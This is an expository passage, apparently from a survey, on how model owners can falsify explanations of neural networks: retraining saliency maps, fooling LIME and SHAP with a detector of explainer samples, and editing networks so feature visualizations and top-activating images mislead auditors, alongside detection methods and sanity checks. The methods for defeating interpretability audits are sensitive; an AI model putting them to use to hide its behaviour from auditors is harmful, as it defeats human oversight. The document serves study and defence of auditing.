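Anders and colleagues prove a general version. Let the data lie on a smooth surface of $d$ dimensions within an input space of $D$ dimensions. For any smooth classifier with bounded gradients and any target map, there is another classifier with exactly the same outputs on the data, whose map $h$ satisfies

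$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(h_i(x) - h^t_i(x)\big)^2 \;\le\; \frac{d}{D}$$

where the scores are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The data fix the $d$ components of the gradient that point along the surface, and each of these can miss the target by at most 1. The other $D - d$ components can match it exactly. The theorem covers the gradient, gradient times input and a basic form of LRP.

Anders and colleagues estimate about 30 dimensions for the 784-pixel clothing pictures of FashionMNIST, so the bound is 0.04. This bound is fairly weak, because a map whose scores are mostly below 0.2 is already within that distance of a blank one. The owner can do better by making the free components large, as the factor of 100 does above, until the fixed ones hardly show.

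In their example, a bank decides on loans from gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. An auditor can see the discrimination immediately in the gradient. The bank then adds the applicant's taxes as a third input. Taxes are always 0.4 times income, so $0.4\,x_{income} - x_{taxes}$ is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, and gender's share of the total absolute weight falls from 90% to less than 0.1%. An alert auditor might ask why income and taxes have huge weights whose effects nearly cancel, but a deep network would have no such obvious sign.

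For deep networks, they retrained a copy of the original with a loss that penalized both changes in its outputs on the training images and differences between its saliency map and a target image, a drawing of the number 42. They used a small convolutional network on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. On test images, the maps showed the 42, with a structural similarity to the target of around 0.8. In their examples, the 42 appeared in the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients maps of a single retrained network.

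They report that accuracy changed by about 0.2%. That matches their results on the two simpler datasets, but on CIFAR-10 their figures show a loss of 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points. This result is stricter than the 2019 one because the penalty applies to the model's outputs rather than its accuracy, and because the model's owner chooses the whole saliency map.

### Projecting explanations onto the data

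Anders and colleagues also use the theory to defend against manipulation. They keep only the part of each gradient that points along the data manifold, because this part is identical for any two models that agree on the data. In the two-input example, this projection turns (1, 100) into (1, 0). In the bank example, real applicants can differ in gender, or in income and taxes together, so the projection keeps only those directions. The original and manipulated weights both become approximately (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), and gender again has 88% of the importance.

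To do this, an auditor has to know the directions in which the data vary around each input. Anders and colleagues estimated them for MNIST and FashionMNIST by fitting a flat surface to an image's nearest neighbours in the training set. That failed on CIFAR-10, where a photograph's nearest neighbours show different scenes. For that dataset, they trained an autoencoder for each class and used the directions in which its output can move, which took about 48 hours on four GPUs. They describe the same task on ImageNet as computationally demanding and challenging. The auditor also needs representative data she can trust, but the owner in Heo and colleagues' scenario withholds the training set.

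When Anders and colleagues trained networks to falsify the projected maps directly, those maps resisted manipulation considerably better than ordinary ones. Projection also helps in networks that haven't been manipulated. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) split saliency maps into the part along the data manifold and the remainder, and found visible structure only in the first.

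Smoothing, the remedy for sharply curved networks, offers no such guarantee. The gradient of $x_1 + 100\,x_2$ is (1, 100) everywhere, so SmoothGrad also gives (1, 100). SmoothGrad may therefore have been hard to fool on VGG19 because of the limits of that retraining method, rather than because an owner couldn't build a network that fools it.

### A classifier that detects the explainer's samples

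A model's owner can still deceive people who can query the model but not see its weights. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for tabular data, score each input feature using only the model's predictions. They make many altered copies of one person's record, query the model on each, and fit a linear model to the predictions. LIME weights the copies by how close they are to the original, while SHAP uses weights from game theory. Because the copies change features independently, many describe people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment.

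Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a classifier that exploits this:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is a biased rule and $\psi$ is a harmless one. A random forest trained on real records and altered copies decides which rule applies. Decisions about real people come from the biased rule, while the explainer mostly measures the harmless one.

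They tested the attack on COMPAS, which labels 6,172 defendants by their risk of reoffending, Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities), and German Credit (1,000 loan applicants). The biased rule used only gender for German Credit and only race for the other two. The harmless rule used the loan rate as a percentage of income for German Credit and a made-up feature unrelated to race for the others. The table gives the share of held-out records on which the attack displaced the sensitive feature from first place, and the share on which the finished classifier made the same decision as the biased rule.

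| Dataset | LIME: displaced | LIME: same decision | SHAP: displaced | SHAP: same decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

The attack fools LIME almost completely. In one COMPAS explanation, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to zero and the made-up feature received 0.42. The results for SHAP are weaker than the displacement figures suggest, because the classifier kept only part of its bias. It applies the harmless rule whenever the detector mistakes a real community for an altered copy, and these mistakes changed a quarter of the decisions on Communities and Crime. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, repeated the attack on SHAP and got higher agreement with the biased rule on that dataset, 97% to 99%, but only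 83% on German Credit.

SHAP is harder to fool partly because its scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and an average prediction. When the harmless rule combined two made-up features, this requirement spread the scores more widely, and the attack displaced race in only 67% of cases on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime. The owner also has to guess the auditor's method, since classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

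The attack's success depends on the detector's accuracy, measured here by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. On COMPAS, LIME continued to identify race until the F1 score reached about 0.8, after which the attack worked very well. Against SHAP, the attack began to have an effect at a score of about 0.45, and the effect grew gradually as the score rose.

### Where the explainer looks

If two models give the same output on every real input, an explanation method that distinguishes them must be using something other than those outputs. A gradient also measures changes in directions in which real inputs don't vary. Integrated gradients evaluates the model on darkened photographs, and LIME and SHAP evaluate it on made-up people. These methods all depend on the model's behaviour where real data doesn't constrain it, so the model's owner can manipulate the explanation by choosing the outputs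 there. Feature visualizations can be manipulated in the same way, since they are usually off-distribution images. The linear example shows that none of this requires curvature.

These explanations aren't necessarily false. The gradient (1, 100) correctly shows that the second model's output would change sharply if $x_2$ ever varied, which matters to anyone planning to use the model on new kinds of data. But it misleads someone who takes it to explain the model's decisions on the data it already has.

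An explanation that uses only real inputs avoids the deception but can't distinguish models that agree on all of those inputs. Suppose that race and postcode, both coded as 0 or 1, matched perfectly in a town's records. A model that uses only race and a model that uses only postcode would agree on everyone in the records, and projection would turn both of their gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), into (0.5, 0.5). An auditor could tell the models apart only by testing them on people who aren't in the records, and a dishonest owner controls the answers to those tests.

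The word "fairwashing" predates these experiments and covers more than retraining. *Fairwashing* (2019) left the unfair model unchanged and searched for simple rule lists that closely match its predictions but look fairer, so that the model's owner could present one as the explanation. Retraining is harder to expose than this method because the auditor's own explainer produces the false explanation.

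### Detecting a manipulated model

Carmichael and Scheirer look for the switch between the biased and the harmless rule. An auditor with her own sample of real records compares the model's answer for each altered copy with its answers for the nearest real people. If the neighbours with the same answer are at a distance $d_{same}$ and those with the other answer at $d_{other}$, the score is

$$\frac{d_{other}}{d_{other} + d_{same}}$$

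With distances of 1 to the matching neighbours and 3 to the others, the score is 0.75, which is unremarkable. Reversing the distances gives 0.25. Many scores this low among the altered copies suggest that the model treats them differently from real people.

On the three datasets used by Slack and colleagues, this defence caught every attack without a false alarm. But for LIME, this required an alarm threshold between 0.11 and 0.12, a range the auditor wouldn't know in advance. For SHAP, any threshold from 0 to 0.12 worked. The auditor can also repair the explanation by discarding suspicious copies and drawing new ones until she has enough. On COMPAS, this made race the top-ranked feature again. The experiment used only the original attacks, so it doesn't show how well the defence would work against an owner who expected it.

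Other researchers changed the explainer so that its samples stay closer to real data. Carmichael and Scheirer list three such methods that reduce the effect of the attack: Neighborhood SHAP, EMaP and CLIME. CLIME requires an expert to write down which combinations of features are possible.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called AXE, which scores an explanation by how well its top-ranked features predict the model's outputs on real data, without any artificial inputs. For each person, AXE finds the people most similar on those features alone and checks whether the model's outputs for them match its output for that person. If a model decides only by race, an explanation that ranks race first scores almost perfectly, while one that ranks an unrelated coin flip first would do little better than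 guessing.

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025), Rawal and colleagues report that AXE detected fairwashed explanations with a 100% success rate. They replicated an existing attack and compared AXE with two measures that perturb the inputs. A model's owner can mislead both of those measures along with the explainer. The paper also claims that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes, which is too strong when another feature closely tracks the protected one. If postcode closely tracks race, for example, the two predict the model's outputs equally well. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that there are several strategies for detecting fairwashing, but that none can eliminate it completely in general.

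These detectors work on tables with a modest number of features. Finding similar records is much harder with photographs, as the CIFAR-10 neighbours showed. Carmichael and Scheirer report that Schneider and colleagues tried to detect manipulated Grad-CAM maps by comparing a suspect network with an ensemble of 35 others. Schneider and colleagues concluded that detection is difficult without domain knowledge.

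## Experiments that edit a model to change its feature visualizations

An auditor who no longer trusts saliency maps might visualize the network's units instead. This gives a dishonest owner even more freedom, because visualizations are usually off-distribution images. Geirhos and colleagues exploited this in 2023 by adding units to a network. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024; latest version January 2026) does something similar by retraining the existing weights. Other edits change the top-activating images, which analysts often examine alongside the visualizations.

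### The fooling circuit

Suppose that one unit of a network, F, responds to feathers and another, D, responds to donuts. Geirhos and colleagues wanted a unit A that responds to feathers in photographs but has a visualization showing a donut. They trained a detector, E, to output 1 for natural images and 0 for images from any stage of feature visualization. This is an easy task because the optimization starts from random noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. Two more units, B and C, act as gates, and A adds their outputs:

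$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1-E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

The constant $k$ must be at least as large as any activation of D or F. The table gives a worked example with invented activations and $k = 100$.

| Input | E | D | F | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 1 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Photograph of a donut | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
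| Noise at the start of a visualization | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The same image many steps later | 0 | 40 | 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

For photographs, the large constant shuts off B, so A equals F. During a visualization, the constant shuts off C instead, so A equals D, the donut unit. The optimizer therefore follows the donut unit's gradient at every step and produces an image of a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues built this circuit for every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, so that each class showed the visualization of a class 100 places away. This falsified every visualization in the layer, but top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%, and top-5 accuracy from 88.858% to 88.330%. They attribute the loss to errors by the detector, E, which classified 99.49% of held-out images correctly. When E mistakes a photograph for a synthetic image, the feather unit, for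 example, responds to donuts. They could also replace D with a new unit whose single filter is as large as the image and contains a picture, such as the Mona Lisa.

They also prove that the circuit works perfectly if the detector does, and that a network can contain a perfect detector if the optimization never produces an image that could occur naturally. An auditor could violate this condition by starting from a photograph instead of noise. E would then output 1, and the optimizer would increase the feather unit's activation, at least until the image stopped looking natural.

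### Silent units

The other construction needs no trained detector. It relies on the fact that visualizations usually produce much larger activations than any natural image. Geirhos and colleagues left the original computation $y$ of a ResNet-50 block in place and added a term to its output:

$$\bar{y} = y + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{Conv}(x, \bar\Theta) + b\big), \qquad \bar\Theta = \alpha\,\Theta + \beta\,\Delta\Theta^{\perp}$$

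The new filter $\bar\Theta$ combines the unit's own filter $\Theta$ with a strong perpendicular pattern $\Delta\Theta^{\perp}$, which determines what the false visualization shows. The negative bias $b$ keeps the added term at zero for natural images, hence the name "silent units".

If the new filter's response to natural images never exceeds 10 and $b = -12$, the added term is zero for every natural image. During visualization, the optimizer first increases the original unit's activation, which also increases the new filter's response because the new filter contains some of the original one. Once that response passes 12, the added term becomes positive. From then on, drawing the perpendicular pattern raises the activation most, because that pattern is the stronger part of the new filter.

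In this way, Geirhos and colleagues gave all 512 units of one ResNet-50 layer nearly the same visualization without changing the network's top-1 or top-5 accuracy.

### Gradient Slingshots

Bareeva and colleagues add no units, but they need to know roughly where the optimizer will start. This is easy to predict because standard software starts from random noise centred on zero. The software usually represents the image by its frequencies rather than its pixels, so a point $q$ below stands for a set of frequencies.

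The attack, Gradient Slingshots, reshapes the feature's activation between the starting point and a target image $q^t$. A small ball around the expected start is the slingshot zone, and a small ball around the target is the landing zone. The tunnel consists of all the straight lines from one ball to the other. Inside the tunnel, the edited feature should follow

$$\phi(q) = C - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|q^t - q\|^2$$

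This function is smooth and peaks at the target, and its gradient, $\gamma(q^t - q)$, points directly toward the target everywhere in the tunnel. The feature should stay unchanged outside the tunnel. In a toy classifier with two inputs, all the data lie within 5 units of the origin, while the tunnel runs from around (15, −20) to around (20, −10).

An optimizer with step size $\epsilon$ then moves from $q$ to $q + \epsilon\gamma(q^t - q)$, so each step multiplies the distance to the target by $1 - \epsilon\gamma$. If $\epsilon\gamma = 0.1$, 90% of the distance remains after one step, 35% after 10 steps and 0.5% after 50.

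The proof that the search converges requires $\epsilon\gamma < 1$ and plain gradient ascent without regularization. Analysts normally regularize to get clearer pictures, for instance by shifting, rotating and rescaling the image a little before each step. The ResNet-50 experiment used $\gamma = 200$ and a step size of $\epsilon = 0.01$, so $\epsilon\gamma = 2$. It also used the Adam optimizer, which rescales its steps, so the formula above no longer describes them. The evidence for visualizations made under realistic conditions therefore comes from experiments rather than the proof.

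To produce the hill, Bareeva and colleagues retrain the network on a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_P + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\big\|\nabla f(q) - \gamma(q^t - q)\big\|^2$$

The second term, the manipulation loss, compares the feature's gradient with the desired one at $N$ random points in the tunnel. The preservation loss $\mathcal{L}_P$ measures how much the activations of the feature and the rest of its layer have changed on real images. This is stricter than the condition in the saliency-map edits, which preserved only the network's accuracy or outputs. For transformers, Bareeva and colleagues match the feature's activation to the height of the hill instead of matching gradients. This takes much less computation, but they found it less effective on convolutional networks.

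### How well the retraining works

The visualizations became near-perfect copies of the target on small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but were less exact on ImageNet networks. The table shows edits of the "wolf spider" output unit of ResNet-50, where the target was a photograph of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. Detection is the probability that the unit responds more strongly to a random wolf spider than to a random photograph of something else. Similarity is how close CLIP's vectors for the visualization and the target are, averaged over 100 runs.

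| Weight on preservation ($\alpha$) | Accuracy | Detection | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 76.13% | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 76.07% | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 0.64 | 75.13% | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 71.52% | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 0.40 | 66.58% | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 0.10 | 30.19% | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.14% | 0.61 | 0.53 |

At $\alpha = 0.64$, the edit lowers accuracy by one percentage point. The visualization shows the dog's eyes, its spotted fur and the green of the ball, but not the layout of the photograph. Lowering $\alpha$ to put more weight on manipulation doesn't necessarily help. Bareeva and colleagues suspect that very low values change the feature so drastically that new peaks appear far from the target.

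The detection column shows that the unit can still tell wolf spiders from other things, but the unit's activations may have changed considerably. The score depends only on how the unit ranks images, and it stays at 1.00 even when the network has lost almost ten points of accuracy.

The attack also worked on the units for the first ten ImageNet classes, so its success wasn't specific to the spider unit. In another test, Bareeva and colleagues checked whether editing the spider unit had affected the visualizations of those ten units. Most barely changed. The largest change was for "hammerhead", whose average similarity to one of its original visualizations fell from 0.95 to 0.82.

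Larger networks are easier to edit without an obvious loss of accuracy. Bareeva and colleagues replaced the visualization of the "cat" unit with a goldfish in 16 versions of VGG on CIFAR-10. The narrowest 11-layer version lost 51 points of accuracy, while a version eight times as wide lost 5, and its visualization matched the goldfish more closely. With 19 layers, the loss was 30 points at the smallest width and 2 at the largest. The edited network must store something close to the target image and still perform its original task, and a larger network has more capacity for both.

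The choice of target image also matters, at least when the network has little spare capacity. For a "gondola" unit in a ResNet-18, natural photographs made better targets than a plain grey or pink image or a sketch of a dog. The best target was a bird on water with an outline like a gondola's, perhaps because the unit already responded to such shapes.

### A weapon detector that hides a rifle

Bareeva and colleagues also built an example in which a false visualization would hide a dangerous fault. They trained a weapon classifier on top of the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, but labelled every assault rifle as "non-weapon". The classifier learned to classify all assault rifles as non-weapons while still recognizing 99.30% of other weapons.

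Bareeva and colleagues imagine an auditor who extracts a model's features with a sparse autoencoder, names them from their visualizations alone, and then measures how much each one contributes to the classifier's output. In the unedited model, she would see a feature whose visualization plainly shows rifles and find that it pushes the classifier toward "non-weapon". To hide this, they edited the model so that the feature's visualization looked like a gentoo penguin. For the feature's direction, they used the simplest kind of concept activation vector (CAV), the average activation of 27 rifle photographs minus that of 500 random ones, rather than training a sparse autoencoder.

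The edit raised the visualization's CLIP similarity to the penguin photograph from 0.60 to 0.88. The feature's score for detecting assault rifles stayed at a perfect 1.00. The classifier still let every assault rifle through, and it recognized 98.04% of other weapons. The feature's score for distinguishing penguins from other things rose from 0.50 (chance) to 0.62, so its response to natural images had shifted slightly toward the false label. The edit took about five minutes on one GPU, and the preservation loss used less than 0.3% of ImageNet plus 400 photographs of rifles and penguins.

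### Changing the top-activating images

An edit can change a unit's top-activating images only if it changes the unit's activations on at least some natural images. Those images may be very few, because an analyst who looks at the top ten sees less than 0.001% of the ImageNet training set.

Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, retrained AlexNet with one loss that held its outputs in place and another that changed the top images. They edited whole channels, each of which applies one filter across the image. Their push-down attack lowers each channel's activations on its original top ten. The push-up attack puts chosen images $x^*$ at the top instead, by minimizing

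$$\sum_{j}\sum_{x^*}\sum_{x}\big[\,\|f_j(x)\|^2 - \|f_j(x^*)\|^2\,\big]_+$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the activation of channel $j$ on a training image $x$, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. If a dog photograph scores 9 on a channel and a chosen goldfish photograph scores 4, the loss is 5. It falls to zero once the goldfish overtakes the dog.

Attacking one channel proves little, because setting all of a channel's weights to zero lowers AlexNet's accuracy by only 0.2%. Nanfack and colleagues therefore attacked every channel of a layer at once. In the fifth convolutional layer, push-down replaced nearly all the top images they inspected, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The attack had less effect on earlier layers. The content of the top images, as measured using CLIP, changed about six times as much in the fifth layer as in the first. Push-down also worked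 on EfficientNet, a more recent classifier.

The push-up attack used 100 photographs of goldfish. Afterwards, many channels had some goldfish among their top ten images, and some had only goldfish. But the rank correlation between each channel's ordering of images before and after the attack averaged 0.654, so much of the channels' behaviour remained.

An edit could also satisfy the push-down loss by swapping the channels' roles. If the channel for dogs became the channel for wheels and vice versa, the network would still have both interpretations, but in different channels. Nanfack and colleagues call this the whack-a-mole problem. They compared each channel's original top images with those of all the other channels in the edited network. On average, the closest match was slightly less similar than in the original network, which suggests that few interpretations had moved to other channels.

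The synthetic visualizations hardly changed in these attacks. One channel's visualization suggested cats, while most of its top images showed goldfish. Nanfack and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean synthetic visualizations are more robust, since the attacks didn't target them.

It is debatable whether the goldfish are a false interpretation, since the channel does respond most strongly to them. The mistake would be to infer from ten images how the channel responds to the other million.

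Their last experiment hid a gender bias. They selected 200 units in AlexNet's second-to-last layer that had automatic descriptions relating to people, and retrained the network so that each unit's activations had a similar average and spread for photographs of men and of women. The units' top images became more balanced, and for one unit the ratio of the less common gender to the more common one almost doubled. Accuracy barely changed, going from 56.45% to 56.56%. The gap between the genders in how often the network recognized baseball players fell from 76.92 percentage points to 73.07, so most of that bias remained. But the gap in how often it predicted "bridegroom" fell from 2.67 points to 1.90, a drop of more than a quarter, although the edit was meant to leave the bias unchanged.

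### Changing both kinds of image at once

Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, combined the two aims in an attack called ProxPulse. The attack starts with a few target photographs. For every channel, it estimates the lowest activation among all images within a small distance of each target, and retrains the network to raise that activation. This creates a region of high activation around each target. The optimizer can end up in this region, and similar natural images can fall within it.

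After the attack, most channels in AlexNet's fourth and fifth convolutional layers had the same top images and nearly the same visualization. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The attack also worked on ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201.

However, ProxPulse keeps only the network's outputs fixed, so the channels' functions may have changed. In AlexNet's fifth layer, the channels ranked images much as before, with an average correlation of 0.746. The correlation was −0.276 in the fourth layer and −0.377 in an early layer of ResNet-50. Channels in these two layers partly reversed their rankings, so their functions did change, and their new visualizations may well be accurate.

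Bareeva and colleagues make the same objection. They also tested ProxPulse on their spider-to-Dalmatian task. Accuracy fell to 69.03% with one setting and 58.51% with another, and the visualization moved at most 0.01 closer to the Dalmatian on the CLIP measure. But that task requires one output unit to copy one photograph. Nanfack and colleagues had used ProxPulse to change whole hidden layers with two target photographs, and had found that some visualizations didn't change enough with only one.

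Nanfack and colleagues then tested whether the deception would survive an analysis of the channel's visual circuit, the part of the network that matters most to that channel. To find the circuit, an analyst scores every earlier filter by multiplying each of its weights by the gradient of the channel's activation with respect to that weight, then keeps the filters with the highest scores. After ProxPulse changed the visualization of one AlexNet channel, at least half of the main channels in each earlier layer of its circuit stayed the same. When they kept only 30% of the weights, the original visualization returned, which an auditor could use to expose the edit.

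They responded with CircuitBreaker, which lowers the ranks of the original circuit's most important filters while trying to preserve the channel's own visualization. The resulting circuits contained mostly different filters, and the network's accuracy stayed about the same. The attack was less effective when applied to 30 circuits at once. Accuracy fell from 56.52% to 55.83%, and one of the two circuits they show barely changed.

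Circuits for the edited channels reproduced those channels' activations about as well as circuits in the unedited network did, as long as they kept more than half the weights. This suggests that the new circuits describe the edited network correctly. If so, the main lesson is that two networks can compute much the same thing in different ways, rather than that circuit analysis gives false answers.

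### Comparing visualizations with natural images

An auditor can compare each visualization with the unit's top-activating images. A mismatch, such as a visualization of a penguin for a unit whose top images show rifles, indicates a problem. Bareeva and colleagues recommend this check against their own attack, and they compared the top 100 images before and after the attack. The overlap, measured as the number of images in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.84 for the rifle feature and 0.56 for the spider unit. This means about 91 and 72 of the 100 images, respectively, stayed the same.

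None of the rifle feature's top 100 images showed a penguin. The spider unit's top 100 included only one image of a Dalmatian, but it ranked first. That image alone would have seemed to support the false visualization, so an auditor needs to look at more than the top image.

These figures show that the true meaning remains visible in natural images, but they don't measure how often the check would raise a false alarm on an unmanipulated network. False alarms are possible there because a unit may respond to several unrelated things while its visualization shows only one of them.

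The check works because Gradient Slingshots is designed to leave the feature's response to natural images unchanged. The check should work against the fooling circuit and silent units for the same reason. It fails if an edit shifts the feature's responses to natural images and feature visualizations in the same direction, as ProxPulse does.

| Edit | What changes in the model | Response to natural images | Visualization | Top-activating images |
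|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling circuit | New units | Almost unchanged | Chosen by the owner | Almost unchanged |
| Silent units | New filters | Unchanged | Chosen by the owner | Unchanged |
| Gradient Slingshots | Weights | Slightly changed | Close to the owner's choice | Mostly unchanged |
| Push-up | Weights | Changed most for the chosen images | Little changed | Chosen by the owner |
| ProxPulse | Weights | Changed, in some layers greatly | Close to the targets | Changed |

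Geirhos and colleagues point out that silent units could also alter the top images. With a less negative bias, the added term would switch on for, say, the 5% of natural images that activate the unit most, but the manipulation would then no longer preserve the network's normal behaviour. They did not test this idea.

To defeat the check, an owner therefore has to change what the unit does on real data, and an auditor can look for that change too. After the push-up attack, images from the middle of a channel's activation range would probably still show much of its original role, because the attack left the ranking largely intact. Such images would be less useful after ProxPulse in AlexNet's fourth layer, where the channels had changed far more.

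### How visible the edits are

Computing a feature visualization requires access to the network's weights, so an auditor who can do it can also examine the architecture. Bareeva and colleagues argue that this makes added units easy to find, especially in a standard network such as ResNet-50. The fooling circuit needs a detector that runs from the input to the end of the network, and the Mona Lisa version stores the painting in a filter. Silent units are less conspicuous, but an auditor could look for filters that never activate on photographs. If the network's owner designed the architecture, the auditor has no standard version to compare it with and would have to work out what each unusual connection is for.

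Retraining leaves no such traces. The ResNet-50 in the Dalmatian experiment came from a public release, so an auditor could compare the weights with the original and find that someone had changed them, though not why. If the owner trained the network privately, she has no original to compare it with, as with the saliency-map edits. She could still start the visualization from an unusual point, since Gradient Slingshots prepares a path only from the usual starting region.

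An auditor would notice the manipulation in several of the demonstrations. If all 512 units in a layer have the same visualization, or most channels respond best to goldfish, the auditor learns nothing about the network but has good reason to suspect its owner. The penguin is more dangerous because it replaces one feature among many and looks like something an image model could plausibly have learned.

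## Tests and proofs that need no attacker

Every manipulation described so far required someone to search for a perturbation, corrupt a set of concept images or edit a network. Most people who use saliency maps and feature visualizations face no such attacker, so they might reasonably ask whether the attacks concern them. Researchers have looked for similar faults in networks that nobody has tampered with, and have proved limits on feature visualizations that hold without an attacker.

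### Saliency maps of randomized networks

A saliency map should explain a particular network's prediction, so it should change when someone replaces that network with a useless one. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

The first test overwrites the trained weights with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues did this to an Inception v3 network in 17 stages, from the output end back toward the pixels, and computed a new map of the same photograph at each stage. The second test randomizes the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may have the label 8. They trained networks until the networks had memorized more than 95% of these labels. They argue that if a heatmap of a CT scan looked the same after training on randomly assigned diagnoses, it couldn't have explained anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

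Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. Its maps showed no change however much of the network was randomized, and they still highlighted most of the digit when the network had been trained on random labels. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided-backpropagation map, failed too.

Maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomization, and their absolute scores kept much of their ranking. But when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

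The difference arises because both methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, a background pixel has the value 0, so it scores 0 whatever the gradient is. A white pixel has the value 1. If its gradient is 0.5 in the trained network and −0.4 in the random one, its score changes from 0.5 to −0.4. A heatmap of absolute values shows almost the same brightness in both cases, although the pixel supports the class in the first and opposes it in the second. The digit's shape comes from the image, so it appears in the map of any network.

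The guided-backpropagation maps also looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no neural network. Adebayo and colleagues show how an untrained convolutional network can produce edges. In their example, a single 3×3 filter slides across the image, and the results are passed through a ReLU and added up. The gradient at a pixel then depends on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. Across a uniform patch of sky, the ReLUs are all in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs differs, so the edge stands out. Someone who expects a classifier to rely on the bird in an image will see the bird's outline and may take it as confirmation.

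### Disputes about the randomization test

Critics of the test accept that a map should depend on the network, but they dispute what a large or small change in the map shows. Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that the sign of a score is meaningful in integrated gradients, and that the method passes the test when the comparison includes the sign.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute some of the failures to the choice of images. A standard digit picture contains only a digit. A random network's map and a trained network's map might both highlight it, which would be correct for the trained network. Their agreement would not show a fault in the method.

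Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks with a known correct answer that a random network would be unlikely to match. In one, each image joins two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random one. It passed this test as clearly as the plain gradient did. The evidence consists of example maps, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation depends on the network in at least some cases. For an ordinary photograph of a bird, however, Adebayo and colleagues found that the map stays the same when the network is random.

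The amount of change is also a poor way to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, note that a map of pure noise, redrawn each time, would get nearly the best possible score, because two such maps have nothing in common. Gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise, so noise may explain some of the plain gradient's success.

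Randomizing the top layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. Suppose one channel is ten times as active as another, and both feed into a unit with random weights. Binder and colleagues proved that when the stronger channel raises the unit's activation, the weaker one raises it by more only about 3% of the time. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers therefore tend to dominate the output even after randomization, and an accurate map should still highlight them. In a ResNet-34, skip connections also let many activations bypass some layers. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer, the 1,000 class scores still correlated with the original ones.

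They also ran a test without changing the network, in which they blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Binder and some of his co-authors helped develop LRP, so they have a stake in this result, and they concede that blurring produces partly implausible images. A map that only traces the main object might also do well on this test, since most classifiers rely on that object.

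They recommend using randomization as a yes-or-no test of whether the map responds to the network at all. Used that way, it still supports much of the original division. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tested that, unlike guided backpropagation, leave the gradient unmodified during backpropagation were sensitive to random weights.

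Even a pass on the weight test is easy to over-interpret, because random noise would also give a low correlation between the maps made before and after the weights are randomized. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to its own image classifier, finds a low correlation, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

### Comparing the paths of photographs and visualizations

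Geirhos and colleagues designed a similar check for feature visualizations. Their fooling circuit routes photographs and visualizations through different units, and they wanted to know whether an unedited network does something comparable. Photographs of cats share features such as paws, so they should activate many of the same units on the way to the "cat" output. A good visualization of that output should activate those units too.

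They tested the output layer of Inception-V1, because the class labels reveal what each of its units should respond to. For every earlier layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce. They then rescaled the results:

$$s = \frac{r_{vis} - r_{diff}}{r_{same} - r_{diff}}$$

Here $r_{vis}$ is the average correlation between photographs of a class and visualizations of it, $r_{same}$ is the average between photographs of the same class, and $r_{diff}$ is the average between photographs of different classes. If these were 0.30, 0.38 and 0.28, the score would be 0.2. A score of 0 means that a cat visualization is no more similar to a cat photograph than an aeroplane photograph is, and 1 means that it is as similar as another cat photograph.

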